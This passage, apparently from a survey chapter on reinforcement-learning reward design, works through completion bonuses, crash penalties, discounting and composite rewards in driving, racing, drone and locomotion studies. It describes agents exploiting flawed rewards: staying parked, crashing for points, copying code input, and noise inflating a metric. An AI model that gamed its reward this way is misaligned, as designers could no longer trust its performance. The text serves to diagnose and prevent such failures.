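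b > qc/(1 − q) − m

The required bonus rises steeply with the risk of crashing. With the same penalty, it is 40 points when the agent crashes half the time and 190 when it crashes four times in five. An agent early in training may well crash that often. A bonus large enough for a skilled agent can therefore leave a beginner standing at 90 metres, where it never gets the practice that would make the last stretch safer.

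Setting a huge bonus to be on the safe side has its own cost. Solving the same condition for q shows that the agent will go on whenever its chance of crashing is below

(m + b) / (m + b + c)

With a bonus of 100 and a penalty of 50, the agent accepts a crash risk of up to 110/160, or 69%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require raising the penalty to 10,890. Since the bonus and the penalty together determine how much risk the agent takes, a designer does better to choose the acceptable risk first and set both from it.

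A completion bonus can't change the ranking of two agents that both fail to finish. An agent that runs 90 metres and then crashes earns 90 − 50 = 40 points, while one that never leaves the start earns nothing, although most people would rather the first agent had stayed where it was. To reverse this ranking, the designer has to either make the penalty larger than whatever the agent can earn before it crashes, here up to 100 points, or take those points back when the episode ends. A penalty of 100 raises the bonus needed at the 90-metre mark from 11.4 to about 33.

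### Time costs and discounting

Many designers also subtract something for every step to encourage speed. Whether this helps the agent finish depends on what happens when it stops. Suppose the penalty is half a point per step and the last stretch takes ten steps. If stopping ends the episode, an agent that continues loses five more points than it would without the penalty, and the required bonus rises from 11.4 to 18.6. If the agent instead has to wait until time runs out, 40 steps later, it loses 20 points by stopping and 5 by continuing, so continuing is the better choice even without a bonus.

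But a crash also ends the time penalty. In one of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reconstructed, the car loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second, so it loses 50 points by staying parked for the full 50 seconds but only 10 for a collision. A car with no chance of reaching its destination would score higher by crashing immediately, even without the points it gets for speed. To prevent this, the crash penalty has to exceed the total time penalty for waiting until the episode ends.

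Discounting shrinks the bonus more than the points for the early metres, because the bonus comes last. With γ = 0.99, policy A's return in the first example falls to about 59.5 and policy B's to about 55.9. The bonus must now be more than 12.2, instead of 5, to put B ahead. A bonus of 8, which would be enough without discounting, leaves A ahead. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* therefore treats the ranking of behaviour as depending on both the reward and the discount factor.

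*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the discount factor can also be read as setting the chance that the episode moves to a state with no further reward. At γ = 0.99, the agent acts as if every step carried a 1% chance of ending the episode. A bonus at the end of a 1,000-step task is then worth about 0.004% of its face value, which is too steep a discount for any sensible bonus to offset.

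A computer can do some of this arithmetic. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to find rewards that make a chosen policy the best one. It tests the method on a small textbook grid with a goal and a lava square, where the original rewards are −0.04 per step, +1 for the goal and −1 for the lava. Linear programming produced rewards of −0.0223, +0.6119 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, agents trained on these took 88,364 correct actions on average, compared with 83,666 for the original rewards. But the designer has to know the right policy beforehand, which limits the method in tasks where the purpose of training is to find that policy.

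### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Knox and colleagues made such comparisons with published rewards. Of the 19 publications on self-driving cars they considered, they studied ten closely, and had to write to the researchers behind nine of those because the publications left out parts of the set-up. Cars couldn't collide in one of the ten tasks, so they estimated undiscounted returns for the other nine rewards. As reported in the first section, seven of the nine gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked.

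The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It pays one point per metre along the route and deducts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car earns about 1,003 points for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. All seven rewards that failed the test pay for speed or distance in some form. The two that passed don't. They deduct a little for every step and much more for a collision, and one of them adds a point for arriving. (One of the seven comes from a racing game, which the researchers say shouldn't have to meet real-world safety standards.)

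That test is easy to pass, since it only asks whether a certain crash is worse than not driving. A harder one asks how much risk of a crash the reward tolerates. It looks for the *indifference point*, the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return of each kind of trip. For one of the two rewards that passed, the returns are −1 for parking, 0.8 for success and −10.1 for a crash, which gives p = 0.83. A car that crashed on one trip in seven would therefore score better than a parked one. The other reward is stricter, with p = 0.96, but its trips are only about 40 metres long, so it still tolerates about one collision per kilometre.

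To estimate how often drunk teenagers crash, Knox and colleagues multiplied the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37. A car that crashes 2,000 times as often as that would be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards. These estimates rest on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, but the assumptions would have to be extremely inaccurate to explain such a large difference.

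The two tests are part of a list of eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward is faulty, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Finding or example in driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Reward for helpful-looking behaviour, with no argument that it is harmless | 13 of 19 publications used shaping; none of the eight studied closely separated it from the true reward |
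| 2. Preference order | Two episodes that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The success rate at which a gamble equals playing safe | 9 of 9 tolerate more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad habits that raise the return | No drastic case, but a racing car kept to the middle of the track when other lines were faster |
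| 5. Missing outcomes | Results that people care about and the reward omits | Passenger comfort |
| 6. Double counting | Two terms that measure the same result | A collision penalty and a charge for repairs |
| 7. Trial and error | Weights tuned until the agent behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, discount factor, step length or ending conditions | 9 of 10 publications |

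Tuning a reward by trial and error is a warning sign because it fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one training length. A longer run may then expose faults that didn't appear during tuning.

Designers have reason to keep crash penalties small, because an agent that still crashes often may correctly learn from a severe penalty that it is better off not driving, and then it never improves. On the 100-metre course with a bonus of 100, finishing earns 200 points and crashing halfway earns 50 − c, where c is the crash penalty. For staying put to be the better choice unless the agent finishes at least 99 runs in 100, c must be 19,850. But an agent that finishes half its runs gains from driving only if c is below 250, and one that finishes nine in ten only if c is below 1,850.

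Knox and colleagues reply that the reward defines the task, including the risk that people would accept, and so shouldn't depend on the agent's skill. A designer can help a beginner in other ways, such as starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. The designer can also treat a low penalty as temporary shaping and raise it as the agent improves. On the course above, the penalty might rise from 200 to 1,500 and finally to 19,850, at which point the agent is learning from the true reward. The arithmetic supports this reply, but the researchers didn't test it, and they leave it to later work to show that agents can learn from rewards that pass their checks.

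### Capping what a failed attempt can earn

Instead of adding a bonus on top of full distance points, a designer can limit the points for failure. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *GTAGym*, do this for tasks based on missions in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which an agent plays by looking at screenshots and choosing keys to press. They trained a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to walk to a destination, with the reward

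R = S + 0.3(1 − S)P

minus 0.1 if the agent takes more than 100 rounds of looking and acting. S is 1 if the agent arrives and 0 if it doesn't. P is the share of the original walking distance that the agent has closed by the end of the episode, and it can't fall below 0. Only the final distance counts.

A success scores 1, or 0.9 if it takes long, and a failure scores at most 0.3, so every success scores at least 0.6 more than any failure. But training maximises the average score, and a certain partial score can still beat a small chance of success. Suppose an agent can stop 90% of the way for a certain 0.27, or try a route that succeeds one time in five and otherwise leaves it back at the start. The second option averages 0.2, and its success rate would have to exceed 27% to make it the better choice. If a failed attempt leaves the agent halfway, the threshold drops to about 14%. If a failed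 attempt loses no progress, any chance of success is worth taking.

The set-up also makes it harder to stop early. If the model declares the task finished too early, the software makes it continue, and the extra rounds count towards the 100-round limit. If it idles past that limit, its reward drops from 0.27 to 0.17.

Chen and colleagues trained the model on 50 generated walks of roughly 90 to 130 metres. On 16 walking tasks outside the training set, its success rate rose from 54.2% to 72.9%. Over all 150 tasks in the benchmark, it rose from 34.2% to 38.9%. The model made large gains in climbing and water tasks and none in driving or flying, and its success rate in shooting fell from 73.6% to 68.1%. In the original game, its success rate on 100 tasks rose from 15% to 23%.

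The experiments don't include a run without the progress term, so they don't show what it contributed. The model could already complete about half of the walking tasks before training. At that rate, if all the tasks were equally hard, all eight attempts in a training group would fail only about once in 500 groups. A reward for success alone might therefore have worked nearly as well, except on the hardest walks.

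Progress points matter more when success is very rare. *Tev* (2026) describes a simulated warehouse task in which an untrained and a trained version of the same model made 192 attempts, in groups of eight, and earned no reward for success on any of them. With that reward alone, the model could not have learned from any of the 24 groups. In *Tev*, failed attempts therefore keep their progress points, even though this makes partial progress part of what training maximises.

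A low cap needn't weaken this signal. Some training methods, including the one used for the walking tasks, rescale the differences within each group of attempts. *Tev* points out that when all attempts in a group fail, the weight on progress cancels out, so the agent learns as much with a small weight as with a large one. What the agent learns from such a group then depends entirely on the progress measure, which *Tev* describes as safe only because its own measure is exact.

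Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-RSI*, switched to a capped reward after studying one without a cap or a bonus. Their first reward for an agent that works on a computer's command line counted the checks that its work passed, scaled by the type of task. In 4,352 attempts, failures collected 50.09% of all the reward, and 48 of them had passed every scenario check but not the final test of success. The new reward is

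R = S + P/(P + D)

where P is now the number of checks passed and D is a constant for the type of task. Every failure scores below 1 and every success at least 1. When Yang and colleagues rescored the same attempts, the failures' share fell to 28.72%. They also point out that this isn't equivalent to maximising the chance of success. An agent that always fails with P = D scores 0.5. One that succeeds 30% of the time with the same number of checks, and otherwise passes none, averages 0.45.

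Extra penalties can make a success earn less than a failure, even when the reward for failure is capped. *Bench2Robust* (2026) also caps the reward for failure at 0.3, but it multiplies the reward for success by factors for length and repetition, so a long and repetitive success can earn 0.15 or nothing.

### Half for progress, half for the solution

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, give progress a larger share. Their agent is a small language model that writes out a path through a maze on a 17-by-17 grid. Let L_min be the length of the shortest path to the goal, L the length of the agent's path, and d the walking distance that remains where its path ends. The reward is

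R = ½ × (L_min − d)/L_min + ½ × L_min/L

where the second term counts only if the path reaches the goal, and neither term can be negative. A path that runs into a wall scores 0 altogether.

A shortest path scores 1. If that takes 30 steps, a 60-step path to the goal scores 0.75, and a path that stops one step short scores 0.48. Reaching the goal again scores higher than stopping short, but a guaranteed near miss still scores almost half as much as a perfect solution. Because hitting a wall reduces the score to zero, an agent one step short should go on only if it is more than 48% sure the last step is right.

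The table compares these rewards by how likely an attempt must be to succeed for its expected reward to be higher than that of a guaranteed near miss, if a failed attempt earns nothing. The figures for failure are upper limits.

| Reward | Failure | Best success | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per metre, bonus of 5 | 100 | 105 | 95% |
| One point per metre, bonus of 233 | 100 | 333 | 30% |
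| Walking task, Chen and colleagues | 0.3 | 1 | 30% |
| Maze, Ramasubramanian and colleagues | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Command line, Yang and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 50% |

Ramasubramanian and colleagues don't compare different splits between progress and solution. They keep the reward and change what training maximises. In place of the average reward, their method takes every threshold τ between 0 and 1 and averages the logarithm of the chance of exceeding it:

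J = ∫₀¹ log Pr(R > τ) dτ

The logarithm makes raising a chance from 1% to 2% count as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. A policy that always scores 0.27 has no chance of exceeding 0.5, so its J is minus infinity. A policy that succeeds one time in five and otherwise scores 0 has a J of log 0.2, about −1.6, so it now ranks higher. In practice, the method estimates these chances from a limited group of attempts, which weakens the effect.

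The maze agents initially found the shortest path between 0.012% and 0.83% of the time. Training on the average reward didn't reliably improve the weakest agents, but the new method did with 16 attempts per maze. With only four, it barely improved an agent that started at 0.024%, presumably because the agent rarely found good paths.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues also trained a language model to speed up C++ programs. The reward was the speed-up factor for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, so a plain copy of the input scored 1. When trained to maximise the average reward, the model learned to copy its input. More than 98% of its programs were correct, and its average reward settled just below 1. The new method produced more incorrect programs but averaged 2.92. The average reward therefore already ranked the better policy higher, but training to maximise it did not find that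 policy.

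## One progress term or a composite of many

The rewards in the last section had a term for progress, a bonus for finishing and perhaps a penalty for crashing. Designers usually want more than that. For example, a car should reach its destination, but it should also stay in its lane, keep to the speed limit and give its passengers a smooth ride. Designers commonly use a *composite reward*, with a separate term for each of these goals. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many such terms, including ones for keeping a safe gap behind the car ahead, finishing quickly, steering smoothly and staying clear of pedestrians. Even if each term is reasonable on its own, the agent trains on a single number, so the way the designer combines the terms determines which ones the agent can ignore and still get a high reward.

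### How terms combine

The simplest method is to add the terms r₁, r₂ and so on, usually with a weight w on each:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the driving rewards they reviewed were unweighted sums. Other designers tuned the weights by hand, although the best weights may change from one manoeuvre to the next.

When reward terms are summed, a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. Suppose an agent on the 100-metre course earns one point per metre, plus half a point for every step it spends in its own lane, and has up to 400 steps. It earns 150 points if it runs to the finish in 100 steps, but 200 if it stands in its lane until time runs out.

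The agent can also make the opposite trade and break a rule to gain progress. Suppose it has only 60 steps and covers one metre per step in its own lane, but 1.5 metres per step in the next lane, where the surface is better. Each metre earns one point, and the designer deducts 0.3 points for each step outside the lane. The agent earns 60 points if it stays in its lane and 60 × (1.5 − 0.3) = 72 if it uses the next one.

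A designer can instead *multiply* progress by a factor for each rule. The factor is 1 if the agent obeys and between 0 and 1 if it doesn't. Standing still now earns nothing, because zero metres times any factor is zero. Running in the wrong lane with a factor of 0.5 earns 45 points, so obeying is better, but with a factor of 0.8 it earns 72 again. With any factor above zero, an agent still earns more by breaking the rule if doing so makes it fast enough.

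Multiplying also goes wrong if the reward can be negative. Suppose the reward subtracts points for effort, and a strenuous step earns −2. A factor of 0.5 for leaving the lane turns this into −1, so the agent gains a point by breaking the rule. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which trains a mobile robot with an arm, therefore requires every term to be zero or more. It also uses a product to put two stages in order. One factor rises as the robot's base approaches the target and levels off once it is near enough, while the other depends on the arm's pose. The robot learns almost entirely from the first factor until it gets near the target, and then from the second.

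Factors of zero also have a drawback, because an agent early in training that can't yet obey the rule gets no reward to learn from. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies a car's progress by six factors, including lane position, speed and comfort. The comfort factor never falls below 0.5 and the other five never fall below 0.1, so bad driving shrinks the reward for progress without making it negative. If all six were at their minimum, though, only 0.0005% of that reward would remain.

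*Ending the episode* is a harsher way to enforce a rule. The agent keeps the points it has but loses whatever it could still have earned. On the 100-metre course, an agent that leaves its lane at 10 metres forgoes 90 points, while one that leaves it at 95 metres forgoes five. The deterrent is therefore weakest just before the finish, unless there is also a completion bonus or a penalty.

Under *strict priority*, or lexicographic ordering, the designer compares policies on the most important objective and looks at the next one only if they tie. If rules rank above progress, no amount of progress can make up for a broken rule. Taken literally, this ranks an agent that never leaves the start above one that finishes after a single step outside its lane. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a driving agent with four ranked objectives (correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort) and a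 threshold for each. Designers have to tune these thresholds by hand, as they do weights, and the method can't treat two objectives as equally important. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend investigating *rulebooks*, which set priorities among rules without thresholds, but the successful uses they cite are in planning software, not rewards.

### Route completion against the Roach reward

Jaeger and colleagues directly compared a product with a sum. They tested their agents in CARLA on 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards. The agents received the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images, so the experiment tested driving, not perception. The benchmark's *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with every infraction.

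The sum came from Roach, a popular driving agent from 2021. Roach earns points for being close to a desired speed, position and heading, which hand-written driving rules calculate at every step.

The alternative, CaRL, has route completion as its only source of points:

r_t = RC_t × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes during step t, so a whole route is worth 100 points. The factors p reduce that amount while the car is breaking a lesser rule. The episode ends if the car commits a serious infraction, which means hitting something, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying 30 metres from its route or standing still for 90 seconds. T is an extra one-point penalty for collisions and running red lights, and is otherwise zero.

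Which reward did better depended on the *mini-batch size*, the number of recorded driving steps that the learning algorithm averages over in each update. These are the driving scores, with the standard deviation across five training runs:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (sum) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (product) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The sum failed because a stationary car could still score quite well, losing points only on speed if its position and heading were excellent. The agents that waited at green lights in the first section were trained on this reward. With the larger mini-batch, the agents didn't drive at all on many routes. By the end of training, they had begun to accelerate but couldn't yet steer.

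To see how an agent gets stuck like this, suppose for simplicity that each of Roach's three terms is worth up to one point per step. A car parked neatly in its lane earns two points per step, or 1,200 over 600 steps. A beginner that drives off and crashes after 100 steps earns at most 300. A good driver would earn 1,800, the highest total, but an agent that has learned to park has to give up at least 900 points before it can learn to drive. With CaRL's reward, the parked car earns nothing, so even clumsy driving is an improvement.

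It is less clear why a larger mini-batch makes this worse. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps smooths out the random variation that would otherwise help an agent escape. There may be a duller reason too. They enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as many steps before each round of updates. If the total stayed at 10 million steps, the agents had only a quarter as many updates to learn from, and some of Roach's collapse may just be slow learning. CaRL's score rose under the same conditions, however, so the sum was at least much more sensitive to the change. (Roach was sensitive to other settings as well. Raising its learning rate without adjusting anything else cut its score from 22 to 2.)

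The larger mini-batches let Jaeger and colleagues collect experience from 128 simulators at once. With 300 million steps and a mini-batch of 16,384, CaRL reached a driving score of 64 and completed 82% of its routes on average. A version trained on 10 million steps had scored 31 and completed 63%. Roach, with its published settings, scored 22, but it had a thirtieth of the larger run's data, a narrower view of the road and a slightly different network, so the difference can't be due to the reward alone. The experiments did not include an agent trained on the Roach reward with 300 million steps.

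CaRL didn't have the best route completion either, although it was trained for that, and it often missed motorway exits. An agent trained by imitation scored 62 and completed 96% of its routes. A rule-based planner that had advance information about hazards scored 73 and completed all of its routes.

### The principles and their exceptions

Jaeger and colleagues give three principles for their reward. The total reward should be finite, so that no loop or long wait can add to it. The reward should specify what the agent has to do, not how. And the best policy under the reward should also be the best under the metric people will judge the agent by.

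Roach's reward specifies how to drive, and an agent trained on such rules can hardly learn to drive better than they prescribe. The target speed never exceeds six metres per second (about 22 km/h), even on roads where other traffic reaches 80 km/h. A training episode ends if the car drives 3.5 metres away from the lane picked by a route planner, so the agent can't choose a lane to suit the traffic. It has to change lanes where the planned route does, and it often hits another car when it does so.

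But CaRL's own reward is also a composite, though of a different kind. Besides route completion, it has five lesser rules, which scale the reward by a factor between 0 and 1, and six grounds for ending the episode. The factor is 0 when the car is on the pavement or in an oncoming lane. It falls from 1 to 0 as the car moves from the centre of its lane to the edge, and also as its speed rises from the limit to eight kilometres per hour above it. It is 0.5 if the car is within a second of a likely collision, and between 0.5 and 1 for uncomfortable driving. The lane-centre rule comes close to prescribing how to drive. Without it, the agents still learned to drive, but they ignored lane markings.

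A reward that multiplies progress by penalty factors also cannot penalize a car for what it does while making no progress. Jaeger and colleagues address this by making some penalties last. In CARLA, a near-collision halves the car's reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds.

The third principle concerns only the best policy and doesn't constrain how the reward ranks the others. Under CaRL's reward, a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway through the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, and one that stays parked earns nothing. The reward fails the comparison from the last section because it ranks crashing above parking. The driving score fails it too, because it multiplies half a route by a factor above zero, so the crash still outscores parking. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty T small so that beginner policies don't lose points for starting to drive. Knox and colleagues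 would call that temporary shaping and want the penalty to rise later.

A second simulator, nuPlan, exposed a gap in the reward. Its scenes are based on recorded traffic and always last 15 seconds, so a car can finish its route early, after which crashing no longer lowers its reward. The agents became aggressive. Jaeger and colleagues added a bonus for every step the car survives, worth 60 of the 100 points in total, and left 40 for the route. This happens to fix the ranking above, since a car that crashes halfway along the route and halfway through the scene earns about 50 points and a parked car earns 60. The fix is slight, though, because driving would still score higher on average than parking for a car that crashed on nearly four trips in five.

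For nuPlan, they also tried a reward that includes a weighted sum of route completion, distance from danger, speed and comfort, with the same weights as the benchmark's own score. With this reward and twice as much training data, the score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 in recorded traffic and from 90.6 to 93.1 in traffic that reacts to the car. In CARLA, the same kind of reward made the agents worse because they learned not to drive. In nuPlan, each scene starts with the car already moving at the recorded driver's speed, so an untrained agent doesn't start out stationary.

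### What a short driving reward leaves out

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained driving agents on a reward whose only terms were for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. On a standard set of nuPlan scenes, these agents got about as far along their routes as a rule-based planner, but they scored 39 out of 100 for comfort, while the planner scored 95. Overall, the agents scored 67 and the planner 92. On a harder set, where cars have to negotiate with each other, both scored about 42 overall, but the agents scored 11 for comfort and the planner 94.

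Adding terms for comfort and lane position to the reward did not make the agents more adaptable. Distelzweig and colleagues trained agents on the shorter and longer rewards for 100 billion steps each, with the same policy driving every car in the scene. Both kinds of agent rarely caused collisions when the other cars used their own policy. They caused far more among rule-based cars, and the increase was larger with the longer reward. The cause is probably the training traffic, which stays the same when terms are added to the reward.

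The balance between terms can matter more than their number. *DriveMind* (2025) compares several older driving rewards. Agents that received only penalties converged to speeds near zero, since a stopped car incurs few penalties. Agents with a reward for moving forward and large safety penalties drove, but too cautiously.

*Driving is a Game* (2025) tested a driving planner with terms for distance, progress and comfort, and found that changing the weights made little difference. Removing a term made a clear difference, and removing the progress term hurt most. In a test with more lane changes and interaction, removing the collision terms did more damage.

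### Racing

The earlier racing experiments favour a modest composite. Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, trained simulated cars, a tenth of full size, to steer round obstacles on a single track. Every car earned one point for a lap and lost one for a crash. Some also earned reward for distance along a reference line, or for speed along that line minus a penalty for straying from it, and others lost reward for steering. The reference was either the centre of the track or the path with the gentlest curves. Over 1,000 laps with random obstacles, the results were:

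| Added reward | Average lap | Laps completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 s | 99.8% |
| Distance, centre line | 10.0 s | 95.8% |
| Distance, gentlest path | 9.9 s | 98.3% |
| Speed and position, centre line | 9.4 s | 99.9% |
| Speed and position, gentlest path | 8.8 s | 94.3% |
| Less steering | 10.2 s | 97.0% |

Rewarding speed and position relative to the centre line beat rewarding distance on both counts. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the distance reward adds only half a point over a whole lap, while the speed term adds up to 0.04 points per step and exceeds that total after 13 steps at full speed. Since rewarding speed amounts to rewarding distance, the two rewards may differ more in size than in what they encourage. The fastest car also finished least often.

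Racing against people adds requirements that measures of progress don't cover. *Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Sophy, an agent trained to race top players of a driving game. Sophy was rewarded for speed round the track and penalised for leaving it, hitting a wall or losing traction, according to the researchers' account in AIwire (2022). But human stewards judge such races and also penalise unsporting driving. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line* explains that the agent could detect contact with another car but couldn't determine who was at fault. In its first match, in July 2021, Sophy was faster than its human opponents but lost, largely because of the stewards' penalties. It won the rematch after learning to avoid them.

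Later Gran Turismo agents have kept this pattern of one main term and a few narrow ones. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024), one penalty stops the agent from cutting corners and another stops it from bouncing off walls to change direction. Both are illegitimate ways to gain progress, so increasing the reward for progress wouldn't discourage them. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives progress the same default weight whether the car races alone or against others, but applies the collision penalty only when it races against others. Language models seem to write composite rewards too. When *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) had one write 200 rewards for the game, the most common terms included progress, collisions, track limits, clean overtaking and a bonus at the finish line.

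With drones, a different measure of progress made more difference than an extra term. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, compared rewarding a drone for the fall in its distance to the next gate with rewarding it only for gates and laps. Both rewards also had small terms for effort and crashes. These are the shares of three-lap runs that drones trained alone completed:

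| Track | Distance to the gate | Gates and laps only |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100% | 100% |
| Figure of eight, obstacles | 0% | 98% |
| Complex track | 98% | 94% |
| Complex track, obstacles | 0% | 0% |

On clear tracks, the drones with the distance reward were faster. They failed on tracks with obstacles, which forced a drone to move away from a gate before it could reach it, as in the horseshoe problem from earlier. Pasumarti and colleagues then trained drones against an opponent and gave more points for passing a gate first. These drones won 91% of their simulated races on average and could also fly the tracks with obstacles. When a term for overtaking was added to the distance reward instead, the drones still failed among obstacles and often lost more races than before, perhaps because the two terms were hard to balance.

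### Running and walking

*Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known case for a single progress term. The study trained three simulated bodies to run: a two-legged walker, a four-legged body and a humanoid. It rewarded them mainly for forward speed and generated a new obstacle course for every episode. The walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, although the reward had no term for jumping or crouching.

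The reward also had other terms. Every body lost a little reward for the force it used in its joints. The walker also lost reward if its torso dropped too low or leaned too far, the other two lost some for leaving the centre of the track, and the humanoid earned a constant amount for each step it stayed up. Heess and colleagues took these terms from earlier work and didn't tune them to produce particular skills. Their result supports leaving *how* to cross an obstacle out of the reward, provided the courses are varied enough for the bodies to learn it, but it doesn't show that rewarding speed alone is enough.

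In a more recent experiment, one progress term wasn't enough. *MAPL* (2026) trained a legged robot on reward models for speed, stability and smoothness, fitted to rankings of 2,000 pairs of attempts. With speed alone, performance stayed near zero. Combining two terms worked much better, and combining all three reached nearly twice the return of the best two-term combination. A robot that keeps falling over can't collect much reward for speed, so the other terms may have helped it start learning as well as walk more neatly.

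### When to use which

A single progress term with firm rules is better supported than a composite when simulated experience is plentiful and the designer can measure progress along a real route of fixed length. The direct evidence is mostly one comparison, which the team that designed the simpler reward ran with one learning algorithm. That algorithm adds up rewards over long stretches of driving. Jaeger and colleagues warn that their reward may be harder to use with methods that learn from one step to the next.

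When experience is scarce, a sum of several reward terms may get an agent further, as Roach's composite reward did with small mini-batches. A sum also makes sense when the agent can't settle into doing nothing, or when the final metric is itself a sum. Before training on a sum, the designer should calculate the total reward for standing still for a whole episode and compare it with what a clumsy beginner and an expert would each get.

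Comfort, posture and sportsmanship justify extra terms, because an agent can make full progress without them. These terms don't have to compete with progress. Distelzweig and colleagues' benchmark scores a drive as

(no collision at fault) × (stayed on the road) × (reached the goal) × (0.5A + 0.3C + 0.2S)

where the first three factors are 1 or 0, and A, C and S are scores between 0 and 1 for following the lane, keeping to its centre and driving smoothly. A smooth drive that ends in a crash scores zero. For training, a designer could put the metres gained in each step in place of the yes-or-no factor for the goal, though none of these studies trained an agent on exactly that reward. On the 100-metre course, an agent with an average quality of 0.6 at every step would then earn 60 points for finishing, and one that stood still with perfect form would earn none. Smoothness could still make up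 for poor centring, but neither could make up for a lack of progress. The weighted sum would need a minimum above zero, so that a beginner with no form at all still earned something for moving.

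## Judging a trained agent that stops short

Suppose a trained agent averages 90 metres on the 100-metre course and hardly ever finishes. The reward may rank stopping above finishing, or the agent may have learned badly under a reward that ranks them correctly. The agent may also have learned the wrong goal, the average may be misleading, or the last ten metres may be impossible. Before training, a designer can run the preference and loophole checks from the section on completion bonuses. After training, the designer can also measure the agent's behaviour, and five steps separate most of these causes.

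### Step 1: Log completion separately

Average progress doesn't reveal how many runs finished. If an agent finishes a 100-metre course in nine runs out of ten and falls at the start of the tenth, its average is 90 metres, the same as for an agent that always stops at 90. The log should therefore record whether the agent finished each episode, how far it got and how the episode ended (a finish, a fall, a time-out or the agent's own decision to stop). The completion check should be based on the state of the world, such as the agent's position relative to the finish line, and not on the reward, because a fault in the reward would then corrupt the log as well.

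A handful of test runs isn't enough to show that an agent can't finish the task. An agent that finishes 10% of the time has a 12% chance of finishing none of 20 runs.

The test runs should also leave out the random variation that most algorithms add to an agent's actions during training, because it can make the agent fail a task it has learned or appear to complete one it hasn't. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid robot that was learning to lift one leg. During training, a measure of foot height stood at 61–69% of its target, but without the noise, the robot didn't lift its foot at all. Random ankle movements had been tipping the foot onto its toe while it still carried about 360 newtons, just over half the robot's weight. In response, Bora counted height only while the foot carried less than one newton.

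### Step 2: Compare returns with an agent that finishes

The next step is to compare an episode that completes the task with a typical episode from the agent, scoring both with the training reward, including its penalties, discount factor and rules for ending an episode. The completed episode can come from a human operator, a simple script or an earlier version of the agent. If the agent's typical episode scores higher, the reward is at fault. If the completed episode scores higher, the problem may be exploration (the agent never discovered that finishing is better) or capacity (its network is too small for the behaviour).

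A classroom exercise in *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) illustrates the comparison. An agent on a small grid can walk eight steps to a goal or four steps to a pit. When the pit carried a reward of +5, the agent learned to walk into it, which looks like reward hacking. But an exact calculation of the best policy gave 6.38 points for going to the goal and only about 4.0 for the pit. The agent had settled on the nearer reward too early. The pit becomes the better choice only when its reward exceeds 7.774. (With the exercise's discount factor of 0.95, these figures fit a goal worth 10 points and a charge of 0.1 per step.)

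Judging a trained agent that stops short requires average returns, because single episodes can mislead. At the fork from the first section, a run that finishes scores higher than one that ends at the wall, but the path that rarely leads to the finish has the higher average return. A recorded finish may also be luck. *First return, then explore* gives the example of a game with a busy highway, where traffic is so random that there may be no policy that reliably repeats a successful crossing.

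Most tasks are too large for an exact calculation, so the designer has to compare the agent with whatever policy is available that finishes the task. If that policy gets more reward on average than the agent, the agent hasn't found the best policy, although another policy might still beat both without finishing. If the finishing policy gets less, it may just be slow or clumsy, so it is worth trying to improve that policy before blaming the reward.

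When finishing does score higher on average, the designer can check the training log, which should show whether the agent ever finished. If it never did, the designer can start some episodes at the 95-metre mark and see whether it learns the rest from there. If it finished occasionally but couldn't repeat it, exploration may be getting in the way. *First return, then explore* calls this *derailment*. A simulated robot in the paper discovered how to grasp an object, but its exploratory actions kept it from learning to do so reliably.

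An agent that can't learn the last stretch even when it starts there may have too small a network or lack information it needs, or the code may have a bug. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists simulator bugs and mishandled final steps among the common failures. For example, if the code drops the reward on the last step of an episode, the agent never receives its completion bonus, however large it is.

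### Step 3: Vary training time and model size

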